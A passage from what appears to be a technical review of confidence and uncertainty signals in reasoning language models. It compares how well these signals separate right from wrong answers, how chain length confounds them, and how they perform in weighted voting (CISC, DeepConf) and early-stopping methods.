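The best-calibrated score was almost useless for telling correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Ranking the four scores by within-question discrimination matched their order of usefulness for weighting votes among answers, but ranking them by calibration error did not. Even the score with the best within-question discrimination ranked more than a third of the answer pairs wrongly.

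Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap in five newer reasoning models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families, on competition maths and graduate-level science. Their best signal was the average difference in log-probability between the most likely token and the 20th most likely. When a model answered two questions with different accuracy, this signal was higher on average for the easier question 74.0% of the time. For separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question, its AUROC was 0.615, ranging from 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.674 for Qwen3-8B. Self-certainty did equally well within questions, but entropy reached only 0.532. Part of the gap comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which count only in the comparison between questions. Without them, the 74.0% falls to 66.6%.

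The two kinds of information also appear at different points in a chain. The first 1,000 tokens were enough to rank questions by difficulty, but short opening passages were close to chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Information about correctness was stronger near the end, and for four of the five models it was strongest in the tokens of the final answer. Even there, the average AUROC was only 0.633.

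### Comparing with cheap predictors

Wrong answers tend to be longer, so length predicts errors even when the marking is fair. *The Illusion of Progress* used the average length of several answers as a signal, with GPT-4o mini as the marker. Its AUROC was 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy at 0.773 and 0.732. This seems at odds with the tests by Santilli and colleagues, where length came last under language-model judges. But the two studies used different models and prompts, and a signal can rank last and still beat chance. Length is easy to compute, so a signal that doesn't beat it adds little. Comparing only answers of similar length, as Braun and colleagues did, is a stricter test.

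A chain's content can also skew its score. Zhou and colleagues found that digits, mathematical symbols and formatting had higher average certainty than ordinary words in all five models. A solution with more formulas can therefore score higher whether or not it is right.

Problem difficulty is an even stronger confounder. Bulut scored 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This score doesn't depend on the solution itself, yet its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that studies have reported for probes on reasoning models.

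Bulut also reconstructed a probe that, according to an earlier study, could predict success from the first four tokens of a solution. The data contained 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model at each of 128 maths problems. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the original result. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, the within-problem AUROC was 0.496 and stayed near chance at every point tested up to token 512. A further analysis found a little information about individual attempts, mostly in three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

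When there is only one answer per question, researchers can instead test whether the signal improves on a predictor that uses only the question. Bulut built such a predictor from the problem's difficulty rating, its topic, simple counts from its text and the name of the model. The predictor scored 0.83 on new problems, and adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens raised the score to 0.85. The sample was small and the confidence interval for the change was −0.05 to +0.17, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

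The type of task can have the same effect as difficulty. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines RAGTruth, a dataset for detecting statements that the supplied documents don't support. Human annotators had found such statements in 86% of the texts Llama-2-7B wrote from structured data, but in only 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Flagging every text written from structured data and nothing else gave an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, then a leading detector based on the model's internal activity, scored 0.732 overall but between 0.395 and 0.636 on the separate tasks. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) notes that pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods.

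### Uncertainty over the course of a chain

Averaging uncertainty over a whole chain discards the order in which it rose and fell. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) keep some of this order in an *uncertainty trace profile*. At every token, they measure three kinds of uncertainty, each for both the next token and the eventual answer. They summarise each of the six curves by its average in the early, middle and late parts of the chain, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A simple classifier uses these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer is right.

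The tests covered five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On school maths problems, the profile's AUROC was between 0.727 and 0.807. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.783, compared with 0.491 for self-certainty, but for Qwen3-0.6B the two were nearly equal, at 0.727 for the profile and 0.728 for self-certainty. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, the profile's AUROC was 0.799 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.519 to 0.672 for the other four models.

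Uncertainty was generally higher throughout wrong chains, and it usually fell less as they went on. Straightness was a less consistent clue, because right chains followed a straighter line in Llama-3.1-8B, while wrong ones did in the models trained specifically to reason.

The profile also reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 on the maths problems using only the first 300 tokens, which suggests that a system could spot failures early. But a short problem may need little more than 300 tokens, in which case the prediction would not come early. Grünefeld and colleagues also generated only one chain per question, so λ is 0, and they did not compare the profile with a question-only predictor. Their result shows that the profile can identify problems a model is likely to get wrong, but not that it can distinguish a failed attempt from a successful one at the same problem.

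### Overconfidence in reasoning models

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, prompted four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) to give a confidence percentage with each answer. Across five question-answering benchmarks, the models often gave more than 85% confidence when they were wrong. High accuracy can hide this overconfidence. A model that always gives 90% confidence is off by only 2 points on a test where it gets 88% right, but by 50 points on one where it gets 40% right.

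More reasoning made the models more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong. Mei and colleagues then had a model review the first chain of reasoning for flaws and state its confidence again. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All four models came out between December 2024 and February 2025, so the exact pattern may not hold for their successors.

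*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) also reports harm from longer reasoning, on a different task where models estimate how confident experts are in statements about the climate. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that in one model, longer chains went with lower stated confidence, with a correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after adjusting for difficulty. This can be consistent with the results of Mei and colleagues, who changed how much reasoning the models did, because the 2026 study compared chains of different lengths at a single setting. A model may write more when it is unsure and still become more confident when a user makes it write more.

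The small models in the 2026 study gave the highest possible confidence on 87% to 97% of questions. Their AUROC was 0.527 to 0.683, and it came from the few answers with lower confidence. A threshold is of little use when nearly every answer has the same score.

### Testing on new subjects and models

A probe may pick up features of one dataset that don't predict correctness in another. The predictor that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia, for instance, did poorly on school maths. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested probes across ten datasets and found some transfer, but little beyond what the model's output probabilities could already predict. It concluded that truthfulness is "skill-specific", with separate signals for different kinds of task. However, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that training on many varied datasets helped a probe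 work on new ones.

Later results range from near chance to very good:

| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues, 2025 | Train on RAGTruth, test on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset | AUROC 0.48 to 0.55 for five detectors |
| *ICR Probe*, 2025 | Train on one dataset, test on another | AUROC of at least 0.66 |
| *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, 2026 | Train on two question-answering datasets, test on a third | No robust transfer, for the new probe or a standard one |
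| *Grounding Probes*, 2026 | Test on question answering from HaluEval, a different dataset | 0.837 to 0.943, but weaker on dialogue and summaries |

How well a probe predicts correctness seems to depend heavily on the subject of the questions. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether models of 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer correctly, using activations from just before the answer began. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions, where they predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did, but they did poorly on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

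Transfer between models can work better than transfer between subjects. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used probes on one model to find false statements in another model's text, and the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own text. This is convenient for monitoring, but it suggests that the probes mostly detect features of the text and the facts rather than a model's private knowledge of its own mistakes. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested this directly and found that, for factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than another model's did. For maths, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage, and on one set of school problems the other model's activations usually did better.

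The threshold may not carry over to a new subject, even when the signal still ranks answers well there. *Grounding Probes* found that its default threshold was further off on new data, so a developer needs some labelled answers from the new subject to set a new one.

### What a good result permits

If the signal's pooled AUROC on new questions is high and clearly above that of length and difficulty, this justifies using the signal to sort answers for review or flag doubtful ones. To choose among several answers to the same question, the signal must also be good at distinguishing the correct answers to that question from the incorrect ones.

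Flags are also less useful when errors are rare, even if the AUROC stays the same. Suppose a signal flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 240 wrong and 140 right answers, so 63% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 20 are wrong, it flags 16 wrong and 196 right answers, so fewer than 8% of the flagged answers are wrong.

Good ranking also does not guarantee better answers. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a question that a model answers five times. The one right answer scores 2, and four identical wrong answers score 1 each. The signal ranks the right answer above every wrong one, but a system that adds up the scores for each answer will choose the wrong answer, which totals 4 to the right answer's 2.

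A confident, correct answer can also rest on bad reasoning. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini grade the reasoning of nine open-weight models from 0 to 100. In the 10% of reasoning chains where each model was most confident, Phi-4-Reasoning was right 79.3% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 77.1% of the time. But Phi-4-Reasoning scored 69.7 for its reasoning in those chains, while the DeepSeek model scored 88.5. Phi-4-Reasoning scored higher, at 81.5, across the most confident half of its chains.

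## Choosing among several answers to the same question

A system that runs a model several times on one question has to turn the results into a single answer. The usual method is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which returns the most common answer. With an uncertainty signal, the system can instead return the most confident answer, give confident answers more weight in the vote, or discard the least confident reasoning chains before voting. The published gains are mostly small, and chain length may account for some of them.

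### Majority voting

Majority voting helps when correct reasoning chains reach the same answer and incorrect ones reach different answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a model that chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time. A majority vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time, but fewer than ten would be enough if right answers counted twice as much as wrong ones.

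Voting can take a lot of compute. Fu and colleagues used it to raise the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition with 30 problems, but they had to generate 511 extra reasoning chains per problem.

Sampling more reasoning chains also lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a larger vote will pick the wrong answer more reliably. Voting doesn't suit tasks such as writing a program, where almost every response is different.

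### Returning the most confident answer

Best-of-N selection generates N answers, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. The scores often come from a separately trained reward model. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) scores answers by self-certainty instead, which adds almost no computation.

Llama-3.1-8B generated between 8 and 64 answers to each question in three sets of maths problems and one set about predicting the output of Python code. Choosing the answer with the highest self-certainty gave an average accuracy of 52.7%, which was better than taking the first usable answer (47.9%) but worse than majority voting (56.1%).

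On the MATH dataset of competition problems, self-certainty was 4.0 points less accurate than majority voting with 8 samples and 6.7 points less accurate with 64. More samples give more chances for a wrong answer to get an unusually high score. Averaging the self-certainty of the chains behind each answer, regardless of how many there were, did even worse. Accuracy fell from 46.9% with 8 samples to 32.9% with 64, because an answer that appeared only once could win with one high score.

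Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of evidence. They ranked the chains by self-certainty and gave the chain at rank r this many votes:

v(r) = (N − r + 1)ᵖ

With p = 0, every chain gets one vote, which is majority voting, and with a very large p, the top-ranked chain decides the result. The best setting raised accuracy from 56.1% to 56.5% on average, and from 63.4% to 64.1% on MATH with 64 samples. The best value of p depended on the number of samples, so a user needs some questions with known answers to choose it.

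Self-certainty is more useful where voting is impossible. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, choosing the program with the highest self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both models tested, and its advantage grew with the number of programs sampled.

### Weighting the votes

Taubenfeld and colleagues call their weighted vote *confidence-informed self-consistency*, or CISC. After each chain they ask the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1, and take the probability of the token "1" as the confidence score c. They convert the scores for a question into weights:

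wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T)

The system adds up the weights of the chains that reach each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. A very high T makes the weights almost equal, as in majority voting, and a very low T gives nearly all the weight to the most confident chain. The choice of T matters because a model's scores for the same question tend to be close together. A score of 0.95 is only 1.06 times a score of 0.90, but with T = 0.1 its weight is 1.65 times as large. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T separately for each model, using 10% of the questions.

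Suppose five chains give the answers A, A, A, B and B, with confidence scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.7. A simple vote returns A by three to two. If the scores themselves serve as weights, A gets 1.0 + 1.1 + 0.9 = 3.0 and B gets 1.8 + 1.7 = 3.5, so the result flips to B. With the other methods, the outcome can depend on the setting:

| Rule | Total for A | Total for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
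| Majority vote | 3 | 2 | A |
| Highest single score | 1.1 | 1.8 | B |
| Ranked votes, p = 0.3 | 3.62 | 3.14 | A |
| Ranked votes, p = 1 | 6 | 9 | B |
| Scores as weights | 3.0 | 3.5 | B |
| CISC, T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | A |
| CISC, T = 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 | B |

Whether the flip is an improvement depends on the score's within-question discrimination.

In tests, CISC with ten chains was as accurate as majority voting with an average of 18.6, which is 46% fewer chains. With five chains, the reduction was 41%. When both methods used the same number of chains, CISC's accuracy was 1.1% higher with ten and 1.6% higher with five, relative to majority voting's accuracy. Each extra chain adds so little to a majority vote that matching even these small gains takes many more chains. Asking for the rating adds only about 20 tokens to a chain of several hundred.

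The ratings also partly matched human judgement. Two reviewers who could not see the ratings found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the low-confidence chains and 33% of the high-confidence ones.

Later tests of weighting were less favourable. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared seven weighting methods with majority voting on eight open-weight models and five benchmarks, using eight answers per question. The models included Qwen3 at two sizes, each with its reasoning mode on and off. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than majority voting. Before the correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted vote returned the same answer as the majority vote in 98.5% of cases.

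The two studies may seem to disagree because of their sample sizes. Taubenfeld and colleagues used about 17,000 questions, while Althoubi's largest benchmark had 500, which is probably too few to detect an improvement of 1%. Althoubi's result still shows that weights rarely change which answer is chosen.

The model's ratings can also be misleading. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) tested much the same kind of self-rating on Qwen3-1.7B, with questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, and reports an AUROC of 0.47, slightly below chance. Of the quarter of answers rated highest, 32.1% were right, compared with 35.4% of all answers, so weighting by these ratings would have favoured the wrong chains.

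### How DeepConf works

Fu and colleagues' method, DeepConf, discards chains as well as weighting them. Its offline version works on finished chains:

1. Generate a large number of chains, such as 512, and record the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at every position.
2. Calculate token confidence at each position and average it over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens.
3. Score each chain by its lowest window, its lowest 10% of windows or its tail confidence (over the last 2,048 tokens).
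4. Keep the 10% or 90% of chains with the highest scores. Out of 512 chains, the stricter filter keeps about 51.
5. Weight each remaining chain's vote by its score, and return the answer with the largest total.

The online version saves tokens by stopping weak chains before they finish:

1. Generate 16 warm-up chains in full and find the lowest window in each.
2. Set a stopping threshold from these 16 scores. The strict setting uses the 90th percentile, which only the top 10% would pass, and the lenient setting uses the 10th.
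3. Generate more chains one at a time, and stop any chain as soon as its current window falls below the threshold. Stopped chains do not vote.
4. After each chain, calculate the leading answer's share of the total weight. Finish when it reaches 0.95 or when the number of chains reaches the limit.

DeepConf sets a new confidence threshold for each question, so the threshold is lower when the model is less confident throughout. Only one or two of the 16 warm-up chains would pass the strict threshold. DeepConf stops a chain because it looks weak, whereas stopping rules for a single chain usually act when its answer seems settled.

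### What DeepConf achieved

Fu and colleagues tested five open-weight models on AIME 2024 and three competitions from 2025: AIME, HMMT (the Harvard-MIT tournament) and BRUMO (from Brown University). They also gave three of the models graduate-level science questions. These are some of the results with 512 chains when they kept the 10% with the highest tail confidence:

| Model | Competition | Majority vote | Filtered vote |
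|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 75.7% |

Across all 23 model-test pairs, the strict filter raised average accuracy from 83.0% to 84.5%. Weighting by tail confidence without discarding any chains gave 83.2%, and keeping 90% of them gave 83.3%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the strict filter, which fits Althoubi's finding that weights rarely change the result of a vote.

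Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The rise from 97.0% to 99.9% is less than one problem, and the fall from 92.9% to 88.9% is just over one. Fu and colleagues averaged 64 runs for each result, but every run used the same problems and drew from the same 4,096 chains per problem. Averaging reduces the luck involved in drawing chains, but not the uncertainty about how the method would do on other problems.

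The online version reduced token use most for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, by 84.7%, while accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. Across the competitions, the strict setting reduced token use by between 44% and 85%, and the lenient setting by between 17% and 59%. The strict setting lowered accuracy most for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, from 82.5% to 78.1%.

These savings are relative to a majority vote that always generates 512 chains, even when the first 16 all agree. On AIME 2024 with Qwen3-32B, stopping low-confidence chains early saved about 30% of the tokens, and also ending the vote once 95% of it agreed on an answer raised the saving to 67%. An ordinary majority vote can also end early when the answers agree, so only part of the saving depends on confidence within the chains.

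### Chain length as a rival explanation

Suppose that in the five-chain example, the three chains for A have 6,000, 5,500 and 6,500 tokens, and the two for B have 3,000 and 3,200. Weighting each vote by one over the chain's length in thousands of tokens gives A 0.167 + 0.182 + 0.154 = 0.50 and B 0.333 + 0.313 = 0.65. The result flips to B, as it did with the confidence scores, even though these weights don't use the model's probabilities. If correct chains tend to be shorter and confidence scores tend to fall with length, a confidence filter may do little more than choose short chains.

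In October 2026, Mallappa tested this possibility in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model generated 16 chains for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 school problems from GSM8K, for a total of 8,000. Mallappa compared only chains for the same problem and left out those that hit the 8,192-token limit without an answer.

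To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicted each chain's score from the logarithm of its length, relative to the other chains for the problem. The new score was the original score minus the predicted one.

| Score | AUROC on MATH500 | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length, with shorter chains ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window after removing length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

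Length was clearly better than DeepConf's score on MATH500 and about equal to it on GSM8K. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, DeepConf's score was no better than chance on either benchmark.

Part of the reason is that DeepConf takes the minimum confidence across a chain's windows. A longer chain has more windows, so it is more likely to have one with low confidence.

Averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't eliminate this effect, because confidence drifts slowly over hundreds or thousands of tokens. The averages preserve these slow changes, so the lowest window average keeps falling as the chain gets longer. If confidence varied independently from token to token, averaging would shrink the random variation by a factor of √2,048, or about 45, and all windows would have almost the same average.

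Mallappa checked this within individual chains, so differences between good and bad chains cannot explain the result. When the measured part of a MATH500 chain grew from its first 2,048 tokens to its first 6,144, the confidence of its lowest window fell by an average of 0.74. Randomly shuffling the token confidences, which keeps their values but removes the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. In artificial signals with the same mix of slow and fast variation but no other structure, the fall was 1.10, so drift alone is enough to produce it.

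The length of a reasoning chain may help indicate whether its answer is wrong. A model that has made a mistake may hesitate more, which lengthens the chain and lowers the model's confidence. Mallappa found that words such as "Wait" came with sharp dips in confidence and were somewhat more frequent in wrong chains.

Filtering did not reliably improve the vote in these tests. On MATH500, majority voting over all 16 chains was right on 92.0% of problems, and none of the filters did better. On GSM8K, majority voting was right on 91.0%, and accuracy with filtering ranged from 87.7% to 93.3%, with no score consistently ahead.

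Early stopping did no better than sampling fewer chains with the same number of tokens. On MATH500, at half the full token count, sampling fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy and the best stopping rule gave 88.4%. On GSM8K, all the methods were within 0.6 points of one another at 40% to 70% of the full token count. A stopped chain uses tokens without adding a vote, so stopping can do better only if it removes enough wrong votes to make up for the wasted tokens.

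Mallappa's audit covers only one small model, on problems much easier than those Fu and colleagues used. Only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both right and wrong answers, so the AUROC values are imprecise, especially for MATH500. At least one chain was right on 92.5% of MATH500 problems, so even a perfect selection method could have gained only half a percentage point over majority voting. The early-stopping results come from simulations on finished chains.

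The chains were also short. Among those with an answer, 44% on MATH500 and 75% on GSM8K were shorter than 2,048 tokens, so DeepConf's score for those chains was their average confidence. DeepSeek-8B's chains on AIME 2025 averaged about 26,000 tokens, based on Fu and colleagues' totals, and drift could matter more or less at that length. Drift also doesn't directly explain results with tail confidence, which is an average over the end of the chain, not a minimum.

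The audit therefore doesn't refute the gains on harder competitions, but it shows that such studies need length as a baseline. In mathematics, length is a hard baseline to beat. Althoubi found that, across questions, length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths problems but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

### Other replications

The best support for DeepConf comes from *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a rival method. The study ran DeepConf's published code on the same four competitions with 512 chains per problem, using four models, two of which (Gemma-3-27B and QwQ-32B) were not in the original tests. Average accuracy was 69.2% for majority voting, 69.8% for weighting by mean confidence and 72.9% for keeping the 10% of chains with the highest tail confidence.

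The filter raised accuracy in nine of the 16 pairs of model and competition, made no difference in six and lowered it in one. The drop was for Gemma on HMMT, where accuracy fell from 20.0% to 13.3%, or from six correct answers to four. The average gain was 3.7 points, or about 18 more correct answers out of 480.

Wang and colleagues also noticed that confidence tends to rise more during a correct chain than during a wrong one. Their own method scores each chain by subtracting the average confidence in its first 10% from that in its last 10%, multiplying the difference by a constant and adding the chain's mean confidence. It then multiplies the average score for each answer by the square root of the number of chains that reached it, so that large groups count for less than in an ordinary vote. Average accuracy rose to 74.6%, compared with 70.2% when they used only the confidence at the end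 of the chain, without subtracting the start.

They also found that correct chains were generally shorter, though not for Gemma on HMMT. When they split each problem's chains into a shorter and a longer half, their method kept its advantage in both. This is some evidence that confidence adds information beyond length in larger models. The split is a weaker test than Mallappa's because chains still differ in length within each half, and it applies to their method, not DeepConf's filter.

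Results outside competition maths are weaker. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026), the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 33.4% of GSM8K problems correctly using DeepConf with eight chains. With majority voting, it answered 31.6% correctly at a sampling temperature of 1 and 41.3% at 0.6, so temperature mattered far more than the confidence filter. MMLU-Pro showed a similar pattern, with 16.8% for DeepConf and 16.2% and 17.8% for voting at those two temperatures.

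*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) used DeepConf to choose the actions of a model that operates websites. On the WebArena-Lite benchmark, the model completed 43.8% of tasks with the best version of DeepConf, compared with 43.2% with majority voting.

### When filtering amplifies a shared error

Filtering by confidence can turn a right answer into a wrong one if the model makes the same mistake in many chains and is especially confident when it does. Suppose that 307 of 512 chains give the right answer and 205 share one wrong answer. A majority vote over all the chains picks the right answer. But if the most confident tenth contains 15 of the right chains and 36 of the wrong ones, the wrong answer wins when the filter keeps only that tenth. Fu and colleagues attribute DeepConf's losses to confidence concentrated on a wrong answer. When they kept the 10% of chains with the highest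 lowest-window scores, accuracy rose in 12 of 20 model-competition pairs and fell in eight.

Reasoning can make shared errors more common. For each question, Althoubi measured the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give answer a. If four of five wrong answers agree, C = (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. Althoubi compared Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off, so the model's weights were the same. On MATH500, turning reasoning on raised the average from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the 32-billion-parameter version. The average rose in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark.

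With reasoning, the remaining errors were more likely to agree with one another, which makes them harder for a vote to remove. Voting didn't get worse overall, because reasoning also made errors rarer. The average share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

*Adapter Thickets* (2026) links this kind of agreement to the benefit of filtering. It compares answers from a base model and three versions trained with reinforcement learning, using 160 votes per question. It reports that keeping only the chains with the highest average log-probability raised accuracy by 0.43 to 0.53 points in three of the four sets of answers, but by only 0.01 points in the set with the most strongly correlated errors. Right answers had a higher median log-probability than wrong ones in that set too, so the signal was still informative even though filtering by it barely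 improved the vote.

A model's confidence also rises when it starts repeating itself, because the next token becomes easy to predict even though the reasoning has not improved. Pathak and colleagues found that many of Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident chains consisted of a short solution followed by repetitive text. Tail confidence is especially vulnerable because the repetition comes at the end.

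The lenient filter, which keeps 90% of chains, largely avoids the risk of amplifying a shared error. In Fu and colleagues' 20 comparisons, its effect on accuracy ranged from −0.21 to +0.73 points and averaged +0.17. The stricter filter had a larger average gain of 1.22 points, but its effect ranged from −4.69 to +9.38. A developer who wants the larger gain therefore needs to test the stricter filter on questions with known answers, using the same model and kind of task.

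## Directing a single chain of reasoning

Voting requires several chains, but a system can also use an uncertainty signal while the model writes a single chain. It can end the chain early, use extra computation on a doubtful step, or choose between possible continuations. Each use should be compared with its own baseline. For example, a stopping rule should beat a fixed token limit, and extra computation at uncertain steps should help more than the same amount at randomly chosen steps.

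### When to stop

Reasoning models often continue long after they have reached their final answer. In *EAT*, Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) interrupted models after each paragraph of reasoning and sampled 128 answers. On some questions, the share of correct answers stopped changing within the first 10% to 20% of the token budget, so the rest of the reasoning was wasted. A system can't detect this point by checking its answers against a reference, so it needs another sign that it can stop.

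Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to predict whether the intermediate answers in a chain of reasoning are right. They split each chain where words such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively" marked a new line of reasoning, and merged the pieces until each contained an intermediate answer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted these answers and marked them right or wrong. The probe's input was the reasoning model's last-layer activations at the end of each piece. During generation, the system stops at the first intermediate answer whose predicted probability of being right exceeds a threshold, and returns that answer. If none does, the chain runs to its normal end.

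They tested this on competition problems from MATH with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Without early stopping, accuracy was 88.6%. A threshold of 0.9 used 19% fewer tokens at the same accuracy, and a threshold of 0.85 used 24% fewer at 88.2%, a loss of about two problems in 500. With a threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%. A rule that always stopped after a set number of intermediate answers reached only about 82.5% with a similar number of tokens.

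Part of that advantage may come from recognising easy problems, where the first answer is usually right. This would be a weakness in a signal for choosing among answers to the same question, but it is useful for deciding when to stop reasoning, because models waste the most reasoning on easy problems.

The probe worked less well on some other datasets. Trained on MATH, it had an AUROC of 0.84 on new MATH problems and 0.83 on GSM8K, but only 0.63 on KnowLogic, a set of logic questions. On AIME problems its AUROC was still 0.76, but its calibration error was 0.28, compared with 0.03 on MATH, so a threshold of 0.85 no longer meant that about 85% of the answers on AIME were right.

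Other rules need only the model's output probabilities. DEER, a method from 2025, interrupts the chain at words such as "wait", has the model write a trial answer, and stops if its confidence in that answer is high. EAT avoids writing the trial answer. After each paragraph it temporarily adds the marker that ends the reasoning and measures the entropy of the next token, E. It then updates a running average M and a running variance V:

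M ← (1 − α)M + αE

V ← (1 − α)V + α(E − M)²

With α = 0.2, the last five or so paragraphs have most of the weight. The system stops when V, corrected for its starting value of zero, falls below a threshold. The test is therefore whether entropy is steady, not whether it is low. A chain whose entropy settles at 1.0 stops just like one that settles at 0.1, even though the model is much less certain of its answer in the first case. This makes sense for saving tokens, since further reasoning doesn't seem to be changing anything in either case, but stopping doesn't indicate that the answer is right.

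On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, EAT reduced token use by 12% to 22% without lowering accuracy. Each check takes about as much computation as generating one token. A small second model can also compute the entropy if it has access to the reasoning. Wang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to determine when to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and a 4-billion-parameter model to do the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

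Confidence in the reasoning text is harder to use. *TERMINATOR* (2026) found that token confidence spikes when the final answer first appears in the chain, then drops immediately as the model writes words such as "wait" or "but". This drop may mean only that the model has started checking its answer, so low confidence, which DeepConf uses to discard weak chains, would be a poor guide to when a chain is finished.

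A trial answer's confidence can also become less reliable as the chain gets longer. *GLOBE* (2026) examined trial answers that passed a confidence test at words such as "wait". Beyond 800 tokens, the share that were correct fell from 78% to 45%, while average confidence stayed at about 0.80. This is probably because the model has finished most of the easy questions by then, leaving the hard ones. A threshold that works early in a chain may therefore accept many wrong answers later.

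### Comparison with a fixed token limit

The simplest way to save tokens is to cut off every chain at the same length. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, compared this with adaptive stopping. One of their examples shows how hard it is to choose the right moment. They told Qwen3-32B that Darrell's and Allen's ages were in the ratio 7:11 and added up to 162, and asked for Allen's age in ten years. The answer is 109. The model's full reasoning took 1,060 tokens, and they requested a trial answer at seven points:

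| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A rule that stops when two trial answers in a row agree would stop after 128 tokens and return 99, which is Allen's age today. Requiring three in a row to agree would give the right answer, but only after 1,024 tokens, and the trial answers would use up most of the small saving in tokens. A fixed limit of 512 tokens would give the right answer with half as many tokens, while a limit of 256 would give 112.

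Dong and colleagues call a question *lost* if the model gets it right with full reasoning but wrong when stopped early. They trained a small classifier to predict from the trial answers whether stopping would lose the question. On held-out questions, they then found the classifier setting and the fixed limit that each used the least computation while losing no more than 5% of all questions. They used a statistical test to make sure the low loss was unlikely to be due to chance.

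Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the fixed limit saved an average of 20.5% of the tokens and the learned rule saved 22.7%. The savings varied widely between tasks. With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, the fixed limit saved 33.6% and the learned rule saved 50.6%. On MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, the learned rule saved 14.3 percentage points less than the fixed limit.

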